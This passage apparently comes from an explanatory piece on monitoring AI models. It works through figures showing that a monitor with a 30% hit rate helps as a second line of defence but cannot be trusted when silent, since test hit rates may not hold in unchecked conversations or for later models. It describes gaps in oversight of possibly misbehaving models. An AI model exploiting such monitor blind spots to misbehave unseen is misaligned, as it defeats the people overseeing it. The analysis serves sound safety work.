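This limited role suits a tool with an uncertain record. When a monitor raises an alarm, someone can investigate and may find evidence that doesn't depend on the monitor. A second line of defence can also be useful even if it misses most problems. Suppose other safeguards miss 10% of harmful actions and the monitor catches 30% of those. The share that gets through falls to 7%. It would stay at 10% if the monitor missed the same actions as the other safeguards, so the monitor's value depends on how much their errors overlap.

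A primary line of defence would have to be trustworthy when it raised no alarm. With a hit rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the absence of an alarm would lower a 1% chance of misbehaviour only to about 0.7%. Even that figure is right only if the hit rate measured in tests also holds in ordinary conversations, most of which nobody checks. The hit rate may not hold for the next model either, and OpenAI warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.
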